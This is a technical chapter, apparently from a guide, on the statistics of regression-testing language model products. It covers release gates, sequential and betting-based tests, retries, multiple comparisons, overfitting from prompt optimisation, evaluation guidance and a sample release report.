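The experiment with a real language model supports checking each category. A small model rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task. Without category checks, some category fell by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs, although the average rose and the category had recovered by the end in every case. With checks against either the current or the starting version, no run had such a loss. The experiment cannot show which reference is best, because each run accepted only about four or five edits, too few for small losses to accumulate. The checks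 also slowed improvement. The average score rose by 44 points without them and by 37 with the starting version as the reference.

With a fixed reference, a product that improves from 90% to 96% can later lose all of that gain and still pass. Hamm and Zhang also consider a stricter rule that compares each category with its best score to date. But the best observed score is partly luck. If a product's true accuracy stays at 90% for 20 releases and each is tested on 200 fresh items, its highest score will be about 94%. A team can avoid holding later versions to a lucky score by replacing the reference only when a statistical test has shown that the new version is better.

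Zhang and colleagues mention another remedy, a total budget for losses, but dividing it among releases soon becomes impractical. A budget of six points over 12 releases allows half a point for each, and showing that an equally good version meets that margin takes more than 12,000 items even if only 5% of results change. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version takes no more items than usual, as long as the team can still run the reference version or has kept its answers. Also comparing the new version with the latest release helps the team find which change caused a loss.

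### The cost of strict gates

A gate can be so strict that it rejects every update, and developers who work with one like that will look for a way around it. Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of three points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. It rejected every proposed update, including some with a higher average accuracy than the old network. For a sample that small, their cautious formula has a margin of error of about 41 points, so no update to a network that was already about 95% accurate could have passed.

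Whether a strict gate is worth its delays depends on how much it costs to pass a bad change and to block a good one. For the support assistant, a five-point drop costs about $5,000 before anybody notices. Suppose one change in ten causes such a drop, the other nine don't affect quality, and wrongly blocking a change costs $1,000 in developers' time. With no gate, the average cost is $500 per change. The table compares two gates, assuming that 5% of results change by chance. One blocks a change only if McNemar's mid-p test shows a regression, and the other requires non-inferiority with a five-point margin.

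| Gate | Items | Blocks an equally good version | Releases a five-point drop | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | 50 | 1% | 78% | $400 |
| Non-inferiority | 50 | 67% | 3% | $620 |
| Regression test | 200 | 5% | 27% | $180 |
| Non-inferiority | 200 | 9% | 5% | $110 |

With 50 items, the non-inferiority gate costs more than having no gate because it blocks two thirds of good changes. With 200 items, it is the cheapest of the four. The objection to strict gates is therefore right for small suites, unless a missed regression costs far more than a delay. If a five-point drop cost $50,000, for example, the non-inferiority gate would be cheaper even with 50 items.

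The table leaves out the time and money needed to run the tests, which matter when developers make dozens of changes a day. The usual solution is to split the tests into several tiers, running fast, cheap ones on every change and slower, more expensive ones less often. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes a suite of 225 cases that tests an agent's surrounding code without calling a language model. The suite takes 2.39 seconds and incurs no model fees, so it runs on every proposed change, while tests of the complete agent run separately. The fast suite can find a broken search filter but not a prompt that makes the model's answers worse.

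*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests one run for testing a single tool, 10 to 50 for a complete task, 20 to 50 for detecting regressions, and 50 to 100 for testing resistance to attacks. The range for regressions is low, because even 50 independent runs of each version reliably detect only drops of about 19 percentage points or more from 90%.

For the support assistant, the tier that runs on every commit could combine fast code checks with 50 model items and an upper-limit gate at 90%. It would block a change only if 40 or fewer items passed or if any failure was severe. The gate would catch a drop in the true pass rate to 70% about 96% of the time, and a drop to 60% nearly always. It would miss most drops of five percentage points, so a pass means only that developers can keep working on the change.

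Before a release, the team would run a larger suite on both the new version and the fixed reference, and require non-inferiority. At 40 commits and one release a week, the commit tier needs 2,000 model runs a week, and a release test with 540 items needs 1,080. Running the release test on every commit would take 43,200. However, a drop that first shows up in the release test could have come from any of the week's 40 commits. The team can rerun the lost items on versions from the middle of the week to narrow down the cause.

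## Early stopping, retries and many checks at once

The error rates calculated so far apply to a test that runs once, on a number of items fixed in advance, to answer a single question. Developers often stop a test early based on the results so far, rerun a failed suite, check 20 categories at once, or try 20 prompts and keep the best. Each of these changes the error rates, sometimes by a lot, but a team can calculate the change and usually correct for it.

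### Looking before the end

Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and the team plans to run 200 items. If the team calculates a 95% interval for the difference once, at the end, the interval wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time. If it also checks after 40, 80, 120 and 160 items, and stops as soon as an interval excludes zero, the error rate is 14%. With ten evenly spaced checks the rate is 19%, and with 50 it is 32%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this effect in 1969. The 95% rate applies to a single check at a fixed number of items, and each extra check is another chance to stop on a false difference. If the team could keep adding items and checking without limit, an interval would eventually exclude zero.

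*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials, in which the team fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same stricter multiplier at each. For five looks, Pocock's 1977 version replaces 1.96 with 2.41, which brings the total error rate back to 5%. A test that runs through all five looks then needs about 23% more items for the same 80% power, but a large difference usually ends it much sooner.

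Arviv and colleagues tried this on stored results from a leaderboard of models that read images and text. The method usually needed at most 40% of the examples when two models differed by more than two points, but typically needed all of them when the difference was less than 1.2 points. In a simulated release decision, where a new model had to beat the old one by at least two points, the method used 63% of the examples on average.

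Early stopping also distorts the score. A test that stops because the drop looks large tends to stop when chance has made the measured drop larger than the true one, so the team should not store that score as the new baseline.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a team check the results after every run. The team chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, such as 90% and 80%. After each run, the team updates a total that measures how much better the lower rate explains the results so far. A pass is slightly more likely at 90%, so it adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118 to the total. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.

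The two error rates set the boundaries. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a missed-regression rate of 10%, they are

ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

The version passes when the total falls to −2.25, fails when it rises to 2.89, and otherwise gets another run. In practice, the developer only has to count:

| Failures so far | Pass at this many passes | Fail with this many passes or fewer |
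|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 5 | 49 | 4 |
| 10 | 78 | 34 |
| 15 | 108 | 63 |

The expected number of runs is the average total at the end divided by the average change per run. If the true rate is 90%, the total ends at −2.25 about 95% of the time and at 2.89 about 5% of the time, for an average of −1.99. The average change is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.037, which gives about 54 runs. If the true rate is 80%, the same calculation also gives about 54. A one-sample test of fixed size needs about 101. (The formulas ignore the small amount by which the total overshoots a boundary, so the real averages are slightly higher. Bhardwaj's worked example for the same rates has lower figures, which do not follow from the paper's own equations.)

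Stopping early saves fewer runs when the true pass rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of about 85.5%, the total doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the test takes about 80 runs on average and sometimes several hundred. The support assistant's new version, with 172 passes and 28 failures, would have a total of −0.85 after 200 items, so the test would still be undecided unless the total had crossed a boundary earlier. A pipeline therefore needs a maximum number of runs, after which it treats the result as inconclusive.

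Bhardwaj measured the savings from sequential testing in experiments with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), which took 7,605 runs and cost $227. In the part that compared the number of runs each test needed, the sequential test used 22 and the fixed test used 100, a saving of 78%. The sequential test used exactly 22 every time because the agents passed every run, and an unbroken series of passes always reaches the boundary after the same number of runs. The 78% saving therefore applies to an agent that never fails. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, the formulas above give a saving of about 46%.

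The pass rate never fell in these experiments, so they could not measure how often the sequential test misses a regression. The paper, a single-author technical report, describes experiments with deliberate regressions as still in preparation. It also reports 86% power for a method that compares patterns such as the number of tokens and steps, but every run passed, so the changes this method detected were not drops in the pass rate.

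Wald's test assumes that every run has the same chance of passing. Items in a suite differ in difficulty, so the pipeline has to run them in random order. If the easy ones come first, the test can pass a bad version before it reaches the hard ones. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for a related sequential method on public benchmark results. The method was supposed to keep errors below 5%, but 20.8% of its verdicts were wrong with a fixed order, compared with 0.5% with a random order.

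Fewer runs do not always make a pipeline faster, because a suite can run hundreds of items in parallel, while a sequential test has to wait for results. In one experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, starting with small batches took about as long as running everything. With a large first batch, the sequential method finished in 1,735 seconds, while two complete runs took 2,385 and 3,212 seconds.

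### Evidence that stays valid

Pocock's method requires a team to plan its looks at the data, and Wald's requires it to choose two pass rates in advance. Newer methods, based on e-values, let a team stop at any time for any reason. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so nobody can expect to profit from them.

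*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such bets to decide whether an agent should keep an edit to its own prompt. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and, like McNemar's test, uses only the items whose result changed. It bets half its wealth on the new version each time, so an item that the new version gained multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and an item that it lost multiplies it by 0.5. If the versions are equally good, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore keep the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight gains, without raising the error rate above 5%.

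To test for a regression, the team bets on losses instead. The support assistant's 14 losses and six gains give a final wealth of 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 4.6, well short of 20. That is as weak as a p-value of 22%, while the exact McNemar test gave 5.8% for the same data. The difference is the price of being allowed to stop at any time. (The wealth could have reached 20 along the way if most of the losses had come early, and the team could then have stopped and reported a regression.)

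A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives an interval after every run, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains the construction. A separate series of bets runs against each candidate for the true pass rate, and the interval keeps the candidates whose bets have not yet multiplied the initial stake by 20. For 180 passes out of 200, a simple version that spreads its bets evenly over all possible pass rates gives 81.2% to 95.7%. This is about 1.7 times as wide as Wilson's interval, which is 85.1% to 93.4%.

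Several recent papers try to narrow these intervals for language model tests. Hsu and Shekhar use the results of earlier models to choose the most informative next question, but found that choosing at random sometimes works better. *CELEUS* (2026) runs two series of bets against each candidate value, one betting that the true value is higher and the other that it is lower. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that testers may also stop because "the budget ran out", which is useful when every call to a model costs money.

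For a routine release test, a few planned looks at the data usually give more power than a method that allows for any stopping time, such as a confidence sequence. Confidence sequences suit a dashboard that people check whenever they like, or a test that a spending limit may cut short.

### Running again until it passes

A gate that requires 45 passes out of 50 releases a version with a true pass rate of 85% about 22% of the time. If a developer may run the gate up to three times and the attempts are independent, the chance that this version passes rises to 1 − 0.78³, or about 52%.

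Retries also help good versions, reducing the chance of blocking one with a true rate of 90% from 38% to 6%. Allowing three attempts therefore makes the gate more lenient, but it does so inefficiently because it ignores the results of the failed attempts. If the team instead combined all 150 runs and required at least 129 passes, it would release the 90% version about 96% of the time and the 85% version about 42% of the time. However, it would always have to run all three attempts.

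These figures assume that each attempt uses new items, but a pipeline normally reruns the same ones. If every item either always passes or always fails, the second and third attempts repeat the first, and the weak version's chance of passing stays at 22%. If 80% of the variance lies between items, its chance of passing within three attempts is about 33%. Retries on the same items therefore do less harm, but they are also less useful, because a version that failed on a suite that happened to contain hard items will probably fail again. Rerunning the suite also wouldn't catch a version that passed because the items were easy.

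Retrying single items is more dangerous. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chromium web browser's pipeline reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the pipeline labels the test flaky and does not block the build. For a language model product, such a rule hides most losses of reliability. An item whose pass rate has fallen from 95% to 50% still passes at least one of six runs 98% of the time, and one whose rate has fallen to 20% does so 74% of the time. Because the rule reruns only failed items, it can raise the score but never lower it.

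Reruns are common in ordinary software too. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers had rerun about 52,600 of them, not counting builds that only needed a maintainer's approval. Of these, 68% changed their outcome without any change to the code, some after as many as 20 reruns. Developers choose which builds to rerun, presumably those whose failure looks accidental, so the 68% is weak evidence about failures in general. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a study of OpenStack in which 55% of code reviews involved repeated builds, and 42% of those changed the test results.

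A failure that goes away can still matter. In 10,000 Chromium builds, Haben and colleagues found that tests with a history of flakiness revealed more than a third of all regressions. The best program they tried for predicting which tests are flaky had a precision of 99.2%, but a team that ignored failures of the tests the program flagged would have missed 76% of the regressions. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) reports that some testing tools discourage using their own automatic rerun option.

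Reruns are even more likely to miss a rare failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that a test that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has only a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 reruns. For a test that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is about 10%. If an assistant discloses a customer's data in one run and not in the next five, the disclosure is still a failure.

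Retrying is still appropriate after the test server crashes, but the team needs a record of the failed run to tell such failures from those of the product. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that current testing frameworks give developers little help recording or replaying the random parts of an agent's work. For all other failures, the team can decide in advance how many times to run the whole suite and then count every result.

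### Many checks at once

If a pipeline checks 20 categories independently, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. False alarms also accumulate over repeated runs. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every night on an unchanged product will raise about 18 a year.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, however the checks are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly more powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m checks, it compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

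Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. Holm's limits are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.050. The two smallest p-values are below their limits, but 0.020 is above 0.0167, so Holm's method finds two regressions. Bonferroni's method would find only one, and testing without any correction would find four. Bhardwaj's framework applies Holm's method across test scenarios.

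With 20 checks, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.25%. A category with enough items for 80% power at the 5% level then has only 37% power, and the team would need 2.15 times as many items to get back to 80%. Part of this loss is unnecessary when the comparisons share the same items, because their results tend to rise and fall together. Arawjo warns that common corrections can be too conservative in such cases.

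Retesting can require fewer test items than a stricter limit. If a category fails at the 5% level, the team tests it again on new items and blocks the release only if it fails both times. The probability of a false alarm is then 0.25% per category, the same as with Bonferroni, but a real regression that each test would detect 80% of the time has only a 64% chance of being detected by both. If nothing has changed, only about one category in 20 needs the second test. The second test must use new items because the old ones may reproduce the chance result that caused the first failure.

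A team can also let fewer checks block a release. It might set separate gates for the overall pass rate and a few severe kinds of failure, and use the other categories only to show developers where to look.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

A developer who tries 20 rewrites of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score is also running many tests. If all 20 are as good as the current prompt, the chance that at least one scores higher is 20 in 21, or 95%, ignoring ties. The winner's score is also too high, like the best score among many releases. If the 20 rewrites are equally good and any two of them get different results on 5% of 200 items, the best score will be about two points above the average of the 20.

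In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this the optimizer's curse. They studied agents that repeatedly edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises the average score on a fixed set of items. In the worst case, accepted edits broke 43% of the items that the agent could already solve. They propose accepting an edit only if a one-sided exact McNemar test shows a significant improvement. The test can also give broken items (losses) more weight than newly solved ones (gains). If a loss counts as much as two gains, eight gains and no losses give a p-value of 3.9% instead of 0.4%. Across four models and five benchmarks, the stricter rule broke fewer items in 19 of 20 combinations and led to a higher final score in all 20.

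ZayxShawn shows how the usual rule behaves when there is no improvement to find. A separate language model proposed edits to the prompts of small models, and the rule compared scores on the same 40 items for each edit. It accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, but 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement on 120 separate items. The betting test accepted almost none. In another experiment, one edit was a large improvement, and both the betting test and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items detected it. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so about five out of 100 useless edits could still be accepted.

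Wang, Zhu and colleagues control the error rate over a series of rounds. In each round, a model proposed eight rewrites of its prompt. A rewrite qualified if it raised the score on 1,500 mathematics tasks by at least two points and lowered the score on 1,500 general-knowledge tasks by no more than two. Their method calculates confidence sequences for all eight rewrites at once, and the permitted error rate shrinks from round to round (3.0% in the first, 0.8% in the second, 0.3% in the third) so that the total never exceeds 5%. In replays of 48 recorded rounds in eight different orders, the method gave the right verdict every time, using 19% of the results on average.

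A common shortcut is to accept the first rewrite that beats the current prompt on a handful of tasks. In the same replays, this shortcut chose a non-qualifying rewrite 58% of the time with three tasks and 77% with 30. The rate was probably higher with 30 tasks because a comparison on three often ends in a tie, which counts as a rejection. When each rule ran its own series of rounds, the shortcut with three tasks accepted 22 rewrites, 18 of which did not qualify, and the final prompts scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics than the originals. The stricter method accepted three rewrites and gained 11.2 points.

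These guarantees cover the fixed set of tasks, not customers' future questions. A product team can get an unbiased score for the winning prompt by choosing it on one set of items, then testing only that prompt and the current one on a different set. The second comparison is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### A suite reused for months

The same selection happens slowly when a team uses one suite for months, because the team accepts only changes that did well on those items. Suppose an edit has no effect on average but permanently changes the results of 5% of the items, each equally likely to improve or worsen. If the team keeps such edits only when the score on its 200 items rises, each edit it tries adds about 0.6 points to the score on average at first. After five tries, the suite shows an improvement of about three points that customers will not see.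 Developers speed this up when they read the failed items and write instructions to fix them.

A larger suite only delays the problem, as ZayxShawn points out, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the suite's size while the number of decisions keeps growing. New items solve it. An agent working alone rarely has a supply of them, but a team whose product has customers can replace part of the suite every few months with recent questions and run the reference version on them too. The team can keep old failures in a separate list, used only to check that they have not come back.

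It also helps to keep some items hidden from developers and run them only before a release. A much lower score on these than on the familiar items is a sign of overfitting. But with 200 items of each kind and a pass rate of about 90%, the margin of error on the gap is 5.9 points, so a single comparison can reveal only severe overfitting.

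## What guidance asks for and what tools and laboratories report

Official guidance on testing language models now covers statistics. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The comment period closed on March 31.

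The draft still seems to be the current version. International guidance from July 2026 cites it, and a list of updates from NIST in early December shows no final text, although the list omits the draft's own announcement too. NIST has since started on another kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, asks for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.)

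### What the guidance covers

The results section of NIST's draft AI 800-2 asks evaluators to analyse their results statistically and quantify the uncertainty, share the details and data, and qualify their claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft names the randomness of the model's replies and the choice of test items as two sources of variation that add together. These correspond to the within-item and between-item variances in Miller's formula. The draft also warns that the prompt's format or the test environment may affect results in ways the analysis does not capture.

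The most useful suggestion for outside readers is that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, because anyone can use the item-level results to make a paired comparison of two models.

The July guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It advises third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests to choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, run each item several times, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. If a language model grades the answers, it advises them to check a representative sample of the grades against human grades.

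The guidance advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model and the judge, including the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also asks them to label each run as debugging, development or final test. In a pipeline, these labels make it harder to rerun a failed suite until it passes, because the failed attempts stay on record as final tests.

The document leaves the interpretation of results out of scope and does not recommend a formula for the interval. An evaluator could follow all of its advice and still report a Wald interval of 100% to 100% after 20 passes out of 20. Arawjo similarly complains that recent guidelines call for confidence intervals but often leave the choice of method to people who have no way of knowing which one suits a small test.

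A release gate also needs a margin, error rates and a rule for inconclusive results. An international body can't set these for a support assistant, because they depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. It could ask teams to write them down before the test. The Network's glossary comes close to recommending this, because it calls preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their objectives and approach before they collect data.

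The Network's advice on splitting test items conflicts with its advice on power. It rightly tells evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to keep separate items for the final test, but it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and only 20% to 30% for the final test. For the support assistant's 200 items, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final test. With 50 items, the minimum detectable drop is about 15 points, compared with 5.7 points for all 200. In a footnote, the Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A team with a release gate should first calculate how many items the final test needs, then tune on the rest.

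### Reliability as a separate result

The Princeton researchers argue that the NIST draft gives too little weight to reliability. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because an agent that solves a task 70% of the time may fail on any given attempt.

Suppose two assistants each pass 90% of 1,000 runs, five on each of 200 items. The first always fails the same 20 items, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing any item on each run. The first passes 180 items on all five runs, but the second passes only about 118. The first is easier to repair because a developer knows which 20 items to look at. However, the margin of error for the average pass rate over the population of items is 4.2 points for the first assistant and 1.9 for the second. The second assistant's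 average is more precise because its items don't differ in difficulty, although customers would find that assistant less predictable.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary, and the comparison includes no models from 2026.

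Two of their results matter for a support assistant. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, the most common rule violations for all models involved wrong charges or refunds, which an overall pass rate does not reveal. Some of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong. When the researchers removed those tasks, nearly every agent's confidence predicted its failures better, because the grader no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

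Five runs are enough to estimate how consistent a product is on average, but not to judge a single item. An item that passes 70% of the time has a 17% chance of passing all five runs and looking perfectly reliable. A report can give the share of items with mixed results, but it should not present the list of "stable" items as certain.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting scheme for software engineering research, recommends giving the average score, the standard deviation between runs (to show consistency) and a 95% interval (to show precision) for every main result. Suppose five complete runs of a 200-item suite score 87%, 88%, 89%, 90% and 91%. The average is 89%, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and the usual 95% interval for an average of five numbers is 87.0% to 91.0%. That interval applies only to these 200 items, and the interval for customers' questions in general would be wider,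 about 86% to 92%.

### How often published benchmarks include statistics

Arawjo cites a survey by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*. It covered 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles were drawn from 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remainder.

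The figure is approximate, mainly because some articles may be misclassified. Two reviewers read a random 46 of the 445 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the survey's questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sampling error matters little except when generalising to other publications, because the 445 articles are nearly all the relevant ones from those conferences. The survey ends in 2024, the year Miller published his recommendations, so it can't show whether they changed anything.

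The survey also gives reason to doubt some of the reported intervals. A population interval assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks randomly sampled any of their items, and about 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Nearly half contained synthetic examples, which may be related to one another, as items from the same template are.

*FlyAOC* (2026), a test of agents that curate knowledge about fruit-fly genes, lists five influential agent benchmarks that report scores without formal intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It notes that each task can require a long series of actions and paid calls to a model. The cost explains why these benchmarks have few repeated runs, but a basic interval needs no extra runs. For a score of 60% on 500 independent tasks, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 55.6% to 64.2%.

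*FlyAOC* reports an interval of this kind. It resamples whole genes, because the facts about one gene are related, and warns readers not to interpret the interval as variation between runs. It treats large gaps as findings about the released runs and describes small ones only as patterns in the scores.

### What testing tools calculate

Most testing tools were built to run tests and store the results. The Network recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot for sending prompts, handling errors and keeping logs. Arawjo reports that two widely used commercial tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offered no measure of uncertainty when he wrote his 2026 paper. The research tool LLM Comparator shows 95% intervals with no explanation of how they are calculated. Arawjo's earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars, which he says invites overconfident decisions.

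These tools change often, so a team should test the version it has installed. It can do this without calling a model, by loading made-up results for which it knows the right answer:

| Made-up results | Interval from the tool | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, all pass | 100% to 100% | Wald or ordinary bootstrap |
| 20 items, all pass | 83% or 84% to 100% | Wilson, Clopper–Pearson or similar |
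| 50 items run ten times each; 40 always pass, ten pass half the time | About 5 points wide | Pools all 500 runs |
| The same 50 items | About 11 points wide | Averages each item first; refers to the population |
| The same 50 items | About 4 points wide | Refers to the fixed suite |
| Two versions, 180 and 172 of 200; 14 items lost, six gained | Drop of −2.4 to 10.4 points | Ignores the pairing |
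| The same two versions | Drop of about −0.5 to 8.5 points | Paired |

The gate needs a similar check, because a threshold in a tool's settings may apply either to the suite's pass rate or to the score a single answer needs to pass. Suppose a judge scores every answer from 0 to 1 and an answer passes at 0.5. If a prompt change lowers every score from 0.9 to 0.6, the pass rate stays at 100%. A developer can test how the pipeline applies the threshold with one set of results exactly at the intended threshold and another that is one pass short.

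Separate packages can do the statistics if the testing tool exports a result for each item. *evalci* reads the output of two common benchmark programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and returns intervals, significance tests or a table comparing many models. Its methods are all decades old, and the package is meant to make them easy to apply to benchmark results.

Arawjo's evalstats takes a spreadsheet in which each row gives an item, a version and a score. Its compare() command chooses a method based on the type of score and the number of items and versions. For pass/fail results, it uses Wilson's interval for each version, Bonett and Price's interval for the difference between versions, and the mid-p McNemar test. It draws each interval as a band that fades outwards through the 68%, 90%, 95% and 99% limits, with no dot at the average, so readers are less likely to focus on a single number.

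When evalstats compares many versions, it widens the intervals so that all of them are correct at once in 95% of repetitions. Eight models with five prompts each give 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. For that many pairs, Šidák's method, which evalstats uses, raises the multiplier for each interval from 1.96 to 3.99, making the intervals about twice as wide. A team that only wants to compare a new version with the current one can avoid this widening by leaving the other 38 combinations out of the analysis.

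The package has limitations that affect pipelines. It can correct for a judge's bias only when there are at least 50 items, and it can't yet combine this correction with repeated runs. Arawjo has left validating the package's intervals for repeated runs to later work.

Its plain-language summary also needs careful reading, because it calls two versions tied when the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level. The support assistant's two versions are tied under this definition, since the interval for the drop includes zero. A pipeline that releases every version tied with the old one blocks a release only when the data show harm, so it does not have a non-inferiority gate.

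### Scores from laboratories and institutes

Readers of a laboratory's test results usually can't repeat the analysis. Leaderboards, companies' blog posts and model cards (documents describing a model and its test results) use incompatible formats and leave out details needed to interpret a score. A reader who knows the number of questions can at least calculate a rough interval. On a test with 198 questions, scores of 92% and 90% are four questions apart. If each score comes from a single run, the unpaired margin of error for the difference is 5.6 percentage points.

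Anyone who tries to reproduce a score also needs to know how many runs it came from, which the model card may not report. The Network advises evaluators to compare their results with the developer's and investigate substantial discrepancies, because a provider may unknowingly serve a degraded version of a model. Suppose a developer reports 92% on those 198 questions and an evaluator gets 88%. Both used the same questions, so the margin of error for the gap depends only on variation between runs. If the within-item variance is 0.05 and both scores come from one run, the margin is 4.4 points, and the gap could be chance. If the developer averaged five runs, the margin is 3.4 points, and the gap is worth investigating.

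Government evaluators have published some results with intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, charts success rates on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete attack. The caption identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals. Such bars are most useful if the reader knows whether they cover the choice of tasks, the variation between runs, or both. A chart that compares models should also give intervals for the differences between their scores.

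### A model report for the support assistant

A release report can fit on one page. The example below assumes that the team drew its 200 items at random from recent customer questions, with no two from the same conversation. It also assumes that the team replaced its 85% gate with a non-inferiority rule before the run.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Change | New prompt; same model, settings, tools and documents |
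| Population | Customers' questions about orders, refunds and cancellations |
| Items and runs | 200 items, one run per version, both on the same day; no missing results |
| Old version | 180 passes, 90% (95% Wilson interval 85.1% to 93.4%) |
| New version | 172 passes, 86% (95% Wilson interval 80.5% to 90.1%) |
| Changed items | 14 lost, six gained |
| Drop | 4.0 points (95% Bonett–Price interval −0.6 to 8.5; one-sided 95% upper limit 7.8) |
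| Minimum detectable drop | 5.7 points with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, if 5% of results change by chance |
| Grader | Language model, same version throughout; passed 57 of 60 answers that staff graded as good and failed 32 of 40 that they graded as bad |
| New version, corrected for grader error | 88% (95% interval 78.6% to 99.2%) |
| Gate | Release if the one-sided upper limit for the drop is below five points |
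| Expected errors of the gate | Holds 9% of equally good versions; releases 5% of versions that are five points worse |
| Verdict | Hold: the upper limit of 7.8 points is above the margin |

Under the old rule, the new version would have passed by two items. The report should mention this if the team changed the rule recently, so that nobody suspects the team of choosing the rule after seeing the score.

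Correcting for the judge's errors strengthens the verdict. This judge shrinks every true difference by a quarter, so the corrected drop is 5.3 points instead of 4.0, with an upper limit of 10.3. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions' answers. Allowing for uncertainty in its error rates would widen the interval further.

Before the run, the team can fill in the rows for the population, the number of items and runs, the minimum detectable drop, and the gate with its expected errors. It can also add the agreed next step after a hold.

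Most people in the company will read only a sentence or two, which could be: "The new version passed 172 of 200 test questions and the old one passed 180. The true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than eight points, so we have not shown that it is within our five-point limit." The report should link to the item-level results so a colleague who prefers another interval or test can calculate it.

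## What a passing result from a small suite shows

A model often passes every test in a small regression suite. Its failure rate could still be fairly high, and a team can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### A run with no failures

Suppose the support assistant passes all 50 items of a small suite. If its true failure rate is f and the items are independent, a clean run has a probability of (1 − f)^50. That is 61% at a failure rate of 1% and 22% at 3%, so neither rate would be surprising. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For n items,

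(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit for a perfect score. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, says the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Drug companies use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect.

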